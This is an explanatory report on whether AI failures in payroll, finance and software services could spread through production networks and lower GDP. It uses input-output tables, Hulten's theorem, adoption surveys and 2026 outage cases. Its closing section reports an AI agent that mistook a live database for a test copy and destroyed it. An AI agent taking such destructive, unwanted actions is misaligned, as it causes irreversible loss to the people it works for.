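# Could AI Failures in Software, Finance and Administrative Services Cause an Economy-Wide Shock?

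## How a failure in one sector reaches the whole economy

Firms buy much of what they need from other firms, including services such as payroll processing, card payments, bookkeeping and staff-scheduling software. The companies that sell these services increasingly run parts of them on artificial intelligence (AI), often using large models rented from a handful of providers. If one of those models failed after many payroll, banking and software firms had built their work around it, wages could go out late or in the wrong amounts, and invoices could be left waiting for approval. A factory with no faults of its own could be unable to release an order because the program that checks its customers' credit had stopped responding.

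Since the 1940s, economists have studied how a failure in one sector spreads to others, mostly using the examples of coal, oil, electricity and car parts. Wassily Leontief, who founded the field with his study of the American economy, described a sudden shutdown of Pennsylvania coal mines that paralysed the textile mills of New England. An analyst needs a map of which sectors depend on which, and a rule for estimating the national loss from one sector's disruption, to judge whether an AI failure in software, finance and administrative services could similarly lower a whole country's gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the value of everything a country produces for final use.

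### Who buys from whom

An intermediate input is a good or service that a firm buys in order to make something else. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2012) counts milk as an intermediate input when a cheese maker buys it and as a final use when someone buys it to drink. An upstream sector sells mainly to other firms rather than to households. Payroll processing is upstream because households generally have no payroll to process. Business software and commercial banking are largely upstream too.

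Statistical agencies publish input-output tables, which show how much each sector buys from every other. The table below is for an invented country that only makes and serves food. The figures are illustrative, and later sections use them again. Business services covers payroll, banking and software, and food makers includes both farms and factories. Each row shows who a sector sells to, and each column shows what a sector buys.

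| Seller | Business services | Food makers | Restaurants | Households | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Food makers | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Restaurants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Value added | 5 | 57 | 38 | – | 100 |
| Total | 5 | 60 | 80 | 100 | – |

Value added is what each sector contributes beyond the inputs it buys, and it consists of wages, profits and taxes. An analyst can calculate GDP from such a table in three ways, as BEA explains for the real one. Adding up value added gives 5 + 57 + 38 = 100. Adding up household purchases gives 20 + 80 = 100. Subtracting the 45 that firms sell to one another from total sales of 145 also gives 100.

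Restaurants spend 2 out of every 80 in sales, or 2.5 per cent, directly on business services. Their total dependence is 5 per cent, because they also spend half their revenue on food, and food makers spend 5 per cent of theirs on business services. Economists record these direct and indirect dependences in a matrix called the Leontief inverse, which adds up the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on back along the supply chain. BEA publishes a version of it as "requirements tables". The chain in the toy economy has only two links, but real supply chains contain loops, since banks buy software and software firms use banks. The sum then has infinitely many terms, which shrink fast enough for the total to converge.

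A restaurant owner who has never heard of a particular AI model may still depend on it if the restaurant's dairy supplier uses an accounting firm that relies on the model.

### Dearer, missing or wrong

If the AI model behind business services fails, the problem can spread from the service firms to their customers through higher prices, services that are not delivered, or services that contain errors.

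Economists best understand how a failure spreads through prices. When the model fails, service firms put people back on the work it did. They still deliver, but each payroll run takes more hours. As Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018) explain in *Production Networks*, a primer on the subject, the price of the service then rises, which raises costs for every industry that uses it. Those industries raise their own prices, which raises costs for their customers. The country becomes poorer even if nobody stops working, because the same output takes more labour.

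A shortage of an input can cause a much larger loss than a fall in its supplier's productivity. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, use the shortage of basic computer chips during the Covid pandemic as an example. A chip worth a few cents can hold up a finished car, because in the short run the car maker cannot find another supplier and contracts keep prices from directing the remaining chips to their best use. They compare the two cases for integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. If the industry becomes 5 per cent less productive and everyone has time to adjust, the loss is about 5 per cent of spending on circuits, or $25 billion. If instead 5 per cent of the circuits fail to arrive, up to 5 per cent of the final goods that contain them go unmade. Those goods are worth around $5 trillion, so the loss could reach $250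 billion, ten times as much.

By the same reasoning, a 10 per cent shortage of business services in the toy economy could block as much as 10 per cent of GDP, because every meal and every packet of food there depends on those services somewhere along its supply chain. Elliott and Jackson present this kind of figure as an upper bound, reached when all producers of the input fail together and all their customers need it. The loss is smaller when some buyers have another supplier that still works, or when a competitor makes the same final product by another method. A shared AI model weakens the protection that a second supplier offers, because two payroll firms that rent the same model would fail together.

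The bound may be much too high for administrative services, at least at first, because businesses can often keep operating without them. A restaurant can still serve lunch when its payroll software is down, whereas a car can't drive without its chip. But some services in the same sector are harder to do without. A restaurant that can't take card payments may lose lunch sales.

Missing inputs can spread the effects of a local disaster across a country, as is well documented. Carvalho and co-authors, cited by Elliott and Jackson, estimate that the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan reduced the country's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. Damage within the affected areas accounts for less than 0.1 points of that. By this estimate, most of the loss fell on firms the earthquake did not hit directly, which were affected through their suppliers and customers.

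Economists who work on production networks have paid less attention to inputs that arrive on time and at the usual price but are wrong. AI may differ most from coal in this way of spreading a failure. Suppose a payroll firm's model misapplies a change in tax rules and for three weeks withholds too little from the wages of every client's staff. The clients pay the normal fee and get a normal-looking result, and an analyst could not detect the error from the payroll firm's sales. Later, several thousand of the clients' finance departments spend days correcting records, and some discover that they hired staff or ordered stock because they thought they had more cash than they did.

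A failure can also spread upstream to suppliers. When a restaurant closes for a week, it stops buying food, and the food maker loses sales even though it has all the inputs it needs. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) gives separate figures for the output each firm loses from missing inputs and from missing demand. Lost demand and finance are discussed after the supply side.

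### Why sales shares add up to more than one

To estimate how a fault in one sector affects the whole economy, economists weight the sector by its sales share, or Domar weight, which is its total sales divided by GDP. In the toy economy, business services has a sales share of 5/100, or 0.05, while food makers have 0.60 and restaurants 0.80.

These add up to 1.45, more than 1, because GDP counts only final purchases, while sales include everything that firms sell to one another. The 40 that restaurants pay for food is counted in the food makers' sales and again in the price of the meals. Agencies call the sum of all sales gross output, which BEA's *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) defines as sales to final users plus the sales to other industries that GDP leaves out. In the second quarter of 2025, American private industries had gross output of $46.7 trillion at an annual rate, according to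 official data republished in the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry*. GDP in the same quarter was $30.5 trillion, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product*. The ratio is 1.53, close to the one in the example, before counting any sales by government.

*How production networks amplify economic growth* (McNerney, Savoie and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratio of gross output to GDP also equals the average number of production steps behind a final good, in an economy that does not trade abroad. In the toy economy, business services use only labour and count as one step. Food makers buy a small amount of business services, so food counts as 1.05 steps. Restaurants buy a lot of food, so a meal counts as 1.55 steps. Weighted by household spending, the average is again 1.45.

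A longer supply chain leads to a larger total loss because losses accumulate along it. If every sector became 1 per cent less productive at once, the toy country would lose about 1.45 per cent of its output, since the restaurants would waste 1 per cent of ingredients that had already cost 1 per cent more to make. The multiple of 1.45 is the sum of all sectors' sales as shares of the country's output. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) calls this sum the input-output multiplier.

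### Hulten's theorem

The rule that connects a sector's trouble to the national total comes from the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. The change in the logarithm of total output equals the sum, over all sectors, of each sector's sales share times the change in the logarithm of its productivity:

Δ log Y = Σᵢ λᵢ × Δ log Aᵢ

Here Y is total output, λᵢ is the sales share of sector i, and Aᵢ is its productivity, meaning how much it produces from a given quantity of inputs. For small changes, a difference in logarithms is nearly the same as a percentage change, so the percentage fall in total output is roughly the sector's sales share times the percentage fall in its productivity.

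The rest of the assessment builds on an illustrative case in which GDP is 100, business services has sales of 5, and the AI failure makes the sector 10 per cent less productive. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.105. Multiplying this by the sector's sales-to-GDP ratio, 0.05, gives −0.0053, so output falls by about 0.5 per cent, from 100 to roughly 99.5.

Sales are the right weight because a sector's extra costs reach households once, whichever firms they pass through. Service firms that are 10 per cent less productive need roughly 10 per cent more labour for the same work, so their bill to customers rises from 5 to about 5.5. Food makers pay 0.3 of the extra 0.5 and restaurants pay 0.2. The food makers sell a third of their output to households and two thirds to restaurants, so they pass on 0.1 to households and 0.2 to restaurants. The restaurants' extra costs are then 0.4, which they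 pass on to their diners. Households end up paying 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 more for the same food out of an income of 100. If restaurants bought all the business services and food makers none, the total would still be 0.5.

The same exercise shows that weighting a sector by its value added would understate the loss. Restaurants have value added of 38 and sales of 80. If they became 10 per cent less productive, they would waste a tenth of their ingredients as well as a tenth of their cooks' time, and the country would lose about 8. Weighting by value added would put the loss at only 3.8.

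This leaves out how people adjust, such as restaurants changing their menus or cooks going to work in factories. The theorem still holds in competitive markets. If firms have already put each worker and each dollar where it earns most, the last dollar earns the same in every use, so moving a few of them around gains almost nothing. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi prove the theorem by imagining a planner who allocates all resources as well as possible. When one sector becomes 1 per cent more productive, the planner gets 1 per cent more of its product from the same inputs and values each extra unit at its market price, so the gain is 1 per cent of the sector's sales. If the change in productivity is small, any further gain from reallocating resources is negligible.

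The theorem is an approximation for small shocks and breaks down when buyers cannot replace what they have lost. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and all American electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 per cent of GDP. The theorem therefore implies that a given fall in productivity at either would cause the same national loss, which is implausible for a large failure.

Using a sector's sales share to measure the effect of a shock also assumes efficient markets. David Baqaee, writing in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), explains that when firms charge more than their costs, sales shares no longer measure the direct effect correctly, and moving resources between firms can raise or lower output even after a small shock. Pricing in software and banking is not perfectly competitive, so for an AI failure the sales share is best treated as a starting point, useful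 mainly because an analyst can look it up.

The American information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data processing, had sales of about $2.6 trillion a year in early 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* series. That is equal to about 9 per cent of GDP. A 10 per cent fall in the sector's productivity would reduce national output by around 0.9 per cent for as long as it lasted.

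Two features of the formula matter for AI. First, it adds up the effects of shocks to each sector. Economists dispute whether independent shocks to many sectors cancel out, but firms that share a model do not fail independently, so their losses accumulate. Second, the analyst has to decide whose productivity has fallen. A service that becomes more expensive reflects a fall in the supplier's productivity, but a service that is wrong largely reduces the productivity of its customers, which are much bigger. If bad records made the toy country's food makers just 1 per cent less productive, output would fall by 0.6 per cent, more than it would from a 10 per cent fall in the business-service sector's own productivity.

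### How large is an economy-wide shock?

A year has about 250 working days, so one working day accounts for about 0.4 per cent of a year's output and 1.6 per cent of a quarter's. These figures are crude, since hospitals and power stations do not close at weekends, but they are enough for a rough check of an estimate. A one-day software outage that cost 1 per cent of annual GDP, for example, would have to wipe out two and a half days of the whole country's output.

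The working definition of an economy-wide shock here is a single event that lowers a country's quarterly GDP by at least 0.5 per cent. That is about the output lost if the whole country stopped work for two and a half hours and never made up the time. For the United States, it was about $39 billion in the first quarter of 2026, based on value added of $7.88 trillion in the St. Louis Fed's *All Sectors; Gross Value Added (IMA), Transactions*.

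No economic principle sets the threshold at 0.5 per cent, and a reader may prefer another number. If it were much lower, revisions to the data could hide a shock that met it. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent a year, a revision of about 0.2 per cent of the quarter's GDP within weeks. At the revised rate, the economy grew by about 1.1 per cent in the quarter, so an event at the 0.5 per cent threshold would have removed nearly half of a strong quarter's growth. In the second quarter, when growth was 2.2 per cent a year, it would have removed almost all of that quarter's growth.

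The threshold is also about the size of the fall in GDP in a mild recession. American GDP fell by roughly 0.3 per cent from peak to trough in the 2001 recession and by about 1.4 per cent in the 1990–91 recession. But recessions last for several quarters and put people out of work, whereas an AI failure might take 0.5 per cent off GDP in one quarter and GDP might be back to normal in the next.

By Hulten's rule, the loss in the illustrative case only just reaches this threshold, and only if the failure lasts the entire quarter. If the service firms recover after one working week, the loss is about 0.04 per cent of quarterly GDP, less than a tenth of the threshold. If the same week brings a 10 per cent shortage of services, and the shortage blocks as much production as Elliott and Jackson's upper bound allows, the loss is about 0.8 per cent, well above the threshold. The two estimates differ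 by a factor of twenty even though the sector, fault and duration are the same, and a gap of that size could account for much of the disagreement about AI and the economy.

### The steps of the assessment

An analyst at a central bank, an insurer or a finance ministry would have to estimate the lost output in stages. The analyst would start with the input-output table and find out which upstream sectors depend on AI, and on whose AI. The next step is to specify how many firms the failure affects at once, and whether the service stops, gives wrong output that nobody notices, or takes actions its users did not want. The analyst could then make a first estimate with Hulten's rule, correct it for large shocks, and adjust it over the first days and weeks as firms find ways around the fault and later catch up on postponed work.

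The analyst then checks whether the supply network spreads or contains the damage, adds the effects of financial trouble and falling demand to the estimate, and tests the result against past outages. Next, the analyst reviews the safeguards and the evidence on whether they work, and finally judges how likely an economy-wide shock is and what it would take to cause one.

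## Finding which upstream sectors depend on AI

An input-output table can show that restaurants buy from payroll firms, but not that those payroll firms run on a rented AI model. An analyst has to use other evidence to estimate four shares: how much of a sector's output comes from firms that use AI, how much of those firms' work the AI does, how much of that work would stop without it, and how much of the stopped work depends on the provider that fails. Multiplying the four gives the share of the sector's output that one provider's failure could stop.

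In the illustrative case, an AI failure makes business services 10 per cent less productive. One invented set of figures that gives this result is 80 per cent for adoption, meaning the share of the sector's output produced by firms that use AI, and 50 per cent for each of the other three shares (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10). If adoption were only 40 per cent, productivity would fall by 5 per cent and GDP by about a quarter of a per cent. Multiplying the shares assumes that they are unrelated, so the true figure is higher if the largest firms adopt AI most and also favour the same provider.

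### Adoption by sector

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Most figures in the table below come from the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and cover the period ending 3 May 2026. The professional services figure, published by Poets&Quants for Undergrads, comes from a longer questionnaire that the Bureau ran the previous winter.

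| Sector | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| Information (software publishing, data processing, telecoms) | 39.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 37.6% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Retail | about 14% |
| All sectors | 19.8% |

The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks sectors nationally by AI use, with information, professional services, education and finance well ahead of the rest. Professional services includes law firms, custom programmers and payroll processors, which American statisticians classify with accountants. Call centres and temp agencies fall under administrative and support services, along with cleaning companies, and that sector is not among the leaders.

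These rates give every firm equal weight, and most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the winter questionnaire, puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the employee-weighted rate reaches 60 to 70 per cent. Large firms produce most of the output, so the weighted rates are the better guide to the first of the four shares, though all of them are below the 80 per cent in the invented example.

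The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so adoption rates before and after that date are not directly comparable. It had asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent of firms said yes in October. It then asked about AI in any business function, and by December at least 17 per cent said yes. Much of that increase probably comes from the new question, as the Federal Reserve (2026) also points out. Neither version tells us much about how heavily a firm relies on AI, because a law firm where one partner polished a letter with a chatbot counts the same as a payroll processor that puts every pay run through a model.

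In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how deeply companies have adopted AI. They took the annual reports that large listed companies must file with the US securities regulator, pulled out the paragraphs that mention AI, and had the language model GPT-5-mini score each company from 1 to 5. A 4 means the company uses AI in production and expects financial results from it. A 5 means AI is central to its strategy and embedded across its operations. In 2025, 11 per cent of companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, and technology companies made up two thirds of that group. Within the technology sector, 62 per cent scored 4 or 5.

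These filings are better evidence than press releases because companies have legal reasons not to lie in them. But a company can mention AI in a filing without relying on it. Yu and colleagues count chip makers as technology firms, and a chip maker may describe AI as the core of its strategy because it sells to AI companies, even though it could still ship chips without its own chatbots. Filings can also omit real reliance, since a bank may depend on a model in its fraud checks and see no reason to tell shareholders.

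### What AI does in those sectors

According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions are sales and marketing (52 per cent of users), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). A firm can do without the first two for a week. IT is harder to judge because it covers both the help desk and the systems that customers log into.

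AI companies' usage data are more detailed. The June Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, classified what people got from conversations in the company's chat and office products. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20 per cent), explanations (9 per cent) and email drafts (7 per cent). For most of these, a person is waiting at the keyboard and could write the email without AI.

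Programs also call models directly through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's September 2025 report found that business API traffic leaned more towards coding and office or administrative tasks than its chat traffic did. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that automated use, in which people hand over a task rather than work through it with the model, still dominated the API. An analyst looking for work that would stop if AI failed should start with API traffic, because there is often no person ready to take over when a program gets no reply.

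A sector's dependence on AI can also change from day to day. Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An outage that would barely affect accountants in May could do far more harm that week. An annual average of dependence hides such peaks, including the one in payroll at the end of every month.

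Anthropic's data cover only its own models, and the API figures include only traffic that customers send to Anthropic directly, so they omit firms that reach Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic also cannot see what happens after Claude replies, so its data do not distinguish a report that nobody reads from one that triggers a million-dollar payment.

### Could the work continue without it?

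Two thirds of the firms that use AI told the Census Bureau that they use it only to augment workers' tasks, and just 2 per cent of all AI-using firms reported a fall in employment because of it. This suggests that most AI in American business assists workers who could carry on without it, but more slowly. If so, the loss from an outage is roughly the time the tool was saving.

Work stops when an AI does a necessary step and nobody is available to do it instead. Suppose a payroll firm's model clears 10,000 timesheet problems a night (an invented figure). The firm's 20 clerks know how to do the work, but at 100 problems each per day they would need five working days to clear one night's load, and another load arrives every evening. An analyst should therefore ask a supplier how long the backlog from one lost day would take to clear, which is more useful than asking whether a manual procedure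 exists.

The number of such clerks may be falling. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are probably ahead of the average firm in adopting AI. A company that stops hiring the juniors who used to do a task slowly loses the ability to take that task back, even if it fires nobody.

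### What happened when AI was taken away

Economists can study a few cases in which people suddenly lost access to AI for reasons unrelated to their work. The best known is in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT until 28 April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

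*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same economists, repeated the exercise with over 36,000 users and got different results. Less experienced developers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones lost productivity on routine tasks. I trust the larger sample more, and it gives little reason to estimate a large loss. Some users also got around the ban, and the chatbot it removed was only four months old, so few firms had built anything around it.

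Outages provide a second source of evidence. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) found that share trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies that had just released news. Some investors were evidently using the chatbot to digest news, and they delayed trades or did not trade without it. Finance is one of the sectors in question, but a brief drop in trading is not the same as lost output.

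For coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps, the closest evidence comes from trials. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI. Taken literally, this means that losing AI for a day in early 2025 would not have slowed such developers. METR reported in February 2026 that when it tried to run a newer version of the trial, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This made the measurement unreliable, but it is also decent evidence that dependence had grown within a year, though developers who are unwilling to work without AI may still be able to.

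The most abrupt withdrawal of AI models in 2026 came in June, when Anthropic took its two newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how analysts and security executives reacted but gives no figure for lost work. It does report that the US Department of War, which had fallen out with Anthropic about three months earlier, said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models in that time. Up to a third might therefore still have depended on Anthropic after three months, even in a large organisation that badly wanted to leave.

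### Software is a separate case

Software firms use AI more heavily than firms in any other sector, but much of that use is for writing software, and finished software keeps running when the tool that wrote it goes down. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

On a day without AI, Google's existing services would keep running on their current code. Of every 100 changes planned for that day, about 12 would have gone through with no human steering, and those would wait. Each of the other 88 has a person who knows what the change is for and could in principle write it by hand, though in practice people would finish far fewer changes than they do with AI. Steering can also involve very little work. Anthropic found that when people use its coding agent, Claude Code, to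 produce a blog post, the median session contains a single human prompt. The 88 per cent figure therefore shows that people are still involved, but not how much they could do without AI.

A one-day AI outage would probably cause little loss, because engineers would still have plenty of AI output to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. A company in that position could spend a one-day outage reading, but after two weeks it would have nothing left to read and its releases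 would be running late.

An AI outage does the most harm when something else breaks at the same time. If a bank's software supplier discovers a serious security hole while its coding agents are down, a repair that would have taken an hour might take until the next evening, leaving every client exposed in the meantime.

By contrast, when AI runs inside the product, an outage affects customers immediately. Expense software that reads receipts with a rented model, for example, stops reading them for every customer as soon as the model stops responding. An analyst should record a software firm's coding tools and the models in its products as separate dependencies, because only failures of the product models reach clients within minutes.

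### Shared models, clouds and chips

Adoption rates don't show whose AI the firms use. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with only one firm has an index of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain.

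| Layer | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | about 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so models and clouds fall below the threshold and the chip layers far above it. Akimitsu concludes that the real chokepoints lie upstream, which seems right for industrial policy. For the failures discussed here, the order of importance is nearly reversed. If the one dominant packaging firm stopped work tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would go on processing payrolls, and the shortage would emerge over months as new capacity failed to arrive. If a model or a cloud region goes down, clients notice within minutes.

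The figure of nine equal-sized model providers is also more reassuring than it should be. The index covers the whole market, while the payroll firms of one country might nearly all have chosen the same model. Providers share clouds and data centres as well, so two of them can fail together. (Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, which is a problem even when every one of them is running.)

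On 23 July 2026, a fault at an infrastructure provider caused errors for some users of ChatGPT, the API and the Codex coding agent for nearly seven hours. According to OpenAI's incident report (2026), the provider's maintenance system removed network routes it should have left alone, and the provider's automatic defences against attack traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. A software company that rented its model from OpenAI therefore depended on this provider even if it had never dealt with it.

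An analyst can trace such links firm by firm using records that companies keep for other reasons. Many software companies publish lists of the subcontractors that handle customers' personal data, largely because of European privacy law, and these lists often name the AI model provider and the cloud provider. Since January 2025, financial firms in the European Union have had to keep a register of their technology suppliers for regulators. Neither source records whether work would stop if a given supplier failed.

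### The joint outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, all had outages at once. Outages at a single provider are common, but Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down together. The times below are Pacific.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
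|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 6:25 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | about 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 to 9:55 a.m. (reports differ) | Routing error |

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That figure is best read as an upper limit. ChatGPT may have worked normally for part of that time, since Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a fix in place by 8:17 and later recorded a second spell of errors. The companies also described raised error rates, with some requests still getting through. Some users complained about Gemini, but Google had not confirmed a wide outage.

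No company has said that the failures had a common cause. The large cloud providers do not appear to have been responsible. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said it was running normally. The most likely link is between Claude and Grok. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's data centres, and Claude's trouble began within minutes of Grok's. If the Memphis outage did hit Claude, firms that kept Grok as a backup for Claude had no backup that morning, because both relied on the same building.

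ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and OpenAI's routing error may have been a coincidence. Some people suggested that users locked out of the other two services had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. OpenAI has not said so, and its brief public record of the incident gives no cause. If the suggestion were right, it would be a problem for firms that plan to switch providers in an emergency, since everyone else would be switching in the same hour.

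Switching providers was hard in any case because, as Ticong points out, a program written for one company's API can move to another's only if someone has built the switch beforehand. Permissions, prompts and stored context all have to work with the second provider, and firms usually don't find out whether they do until they need to switch.

### Why spending on AI understates dependence

Measuring a sector's dependence on AI by how much it spends on AI gives figures that are far too low. Suppose the business-services firms in the toy economy spend 2 per cent of their sales on AI, which is 0.1 out of a GDP of 100. Writing off the whole AI bill would cost 0.1 per cent of GDP. But if losing the AI stops a tenth of the sector's work, GDP falls by 0.5 per cent.

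Akimitsu, writing about chips and minerals, and Elliott and Jackson, writing about circuits, both conclude that the danger is losing a cheap input rather than paying more for it. The Memphis data centre is an example. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, or $15 billion a year. That is about 0.05 per cent of American GDP, so Hulten's rule would give the service a weight of only 0.0005, even though an outage at the data centre might interrupt work at a large share of Claude's business customers.

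Some dependence on AI never appears as AI spending. When a restaurant pays for scheduling software with a model inside it, it records the cost as software. Staff also use AI that their employers have not formally adopted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for work tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms reported using it in a business function. A payroll company that stops replacing clerks who leave, because a cheap model does their work, will report lower costs, but its accounts will not show that it has fewer people who could run the payroll by hand.

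## Specifying how AI could fail in many firms at once

An analyst who knows which payroll firms rent which model can tell which of them could fail together. The size of the loss also depends on what goes wrong. The AI service may stop, which everyone notices within minutes. It may keep running but produce wrong figures for weeks. Or an agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, may delete records its users needed.

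### Outages

In an outage the AI service stops responding, usually because of a fault in the systems around the model. On 25 July 2026 OpenAI released a configuration update that did not match the running version of an internal service. The service could no longer fetch user data, so logins failed, and some users of ChatGPT, the API and Codex got errors for about 50 minutes. Engineers undid the change. An hour and a half later an automated system restored the faulty configuration, because a separate bug had disabled the block on it, and the services failed for another half hour. A hurried security patch can cause an outage in the same way.

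An outage affects every firm using the service at the time, including firms that only bought software with the model built in, though some requests usually still get through. A program detects the failure as soon as it receives an error message, but finding the cause takes longer. During OpenAI's outage on 10 June 2025, engineers announced the cause about six hours after the first notice, according to the company's status log (OpenAI, 2025). The API recovered fully after 13 hours and the other services after 15.

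The provider ends an outage by undoing the change that caused it or by rerouting traffic. During the outage of 23 July 2026, OpenAI began moving traffic out of the affected region about an hour after the errors started. When service returns, customers have a backlog but their records are intact, so an outage is the easiest of the failures to recover from.

A second provider helps only if it is working when the first one fails. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures in the same few hours hurt a firm that relies on switching providers much as one shared failure would. If, for illustration, each provider is down 1 per cent of the time and all three fail independently, they will be down together for about 30 seconds a year, and the 93 minutes of overlapping trouble on 3 September 2026 would be an extraordinary coincidence. If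 two of them share a weakness and always fail together, as Claude and Grok may have done that morning, all three will be down together for about 53 minutes a year, so one dependence that customers could not see would be enough to make such a morning unremarkable.

### Silent errors

In a silent error, the service keeps running but its output becomes wrong. The provider may have changed the model or the software around it, or the model may be out of date, for example because a government has changed a tax rate.

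In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, which had also affected the company's office product Cowork and the toolkit that developers use to build agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the search took so long because each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms depending on when they worked and which features they used.

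Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. Fortune (2026) reported that by then several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a similar episode the previous September, when an investigation also found more than one cause.

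The users, who were programmers, noticed these episodes long before the company could explain them. Programmers find out fairly soon when code does not run, but a bookkeeper has no such test for totals that look plausible and are slightly wrong. The error comes to light when somebody compares the output with a separate record, such as a bank statement or an employee's own count of hours worked, and for some kinds of work that happens once a month or once a year.

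It is hard to predict how many firms a silent error will reach. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users had problems that customers calling Claude directly through the API did not, though both groups used the same models. An error in the model itself would have affected both groups, but only in work that triggered it.

The provider can withdraw a bad update in an hour, but correcting the wrong invoices it has already produced takes much longer. By then they are in the buyers' accounts, in their tax records and perhaps in a loan application, and someone has to find and correct each one. The cost of a silent error depends mostly on how much wrong output accumulates before anyone checks, whereas the cost of an outage stops growing when service returns.

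### Misbehaviour

An AI agent misbehaves when it takes actions its users did not want, such as deleting a database, overwriting customer records or shutting down a service that others are using. Usually the agent has misread an instruction or made a false assumption about where it is working, and it has permission to do something drastic. Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly "The database is destroyed. It's my fault", the agent's own report), describes a July 2026 case in which an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups saved only some of the data.

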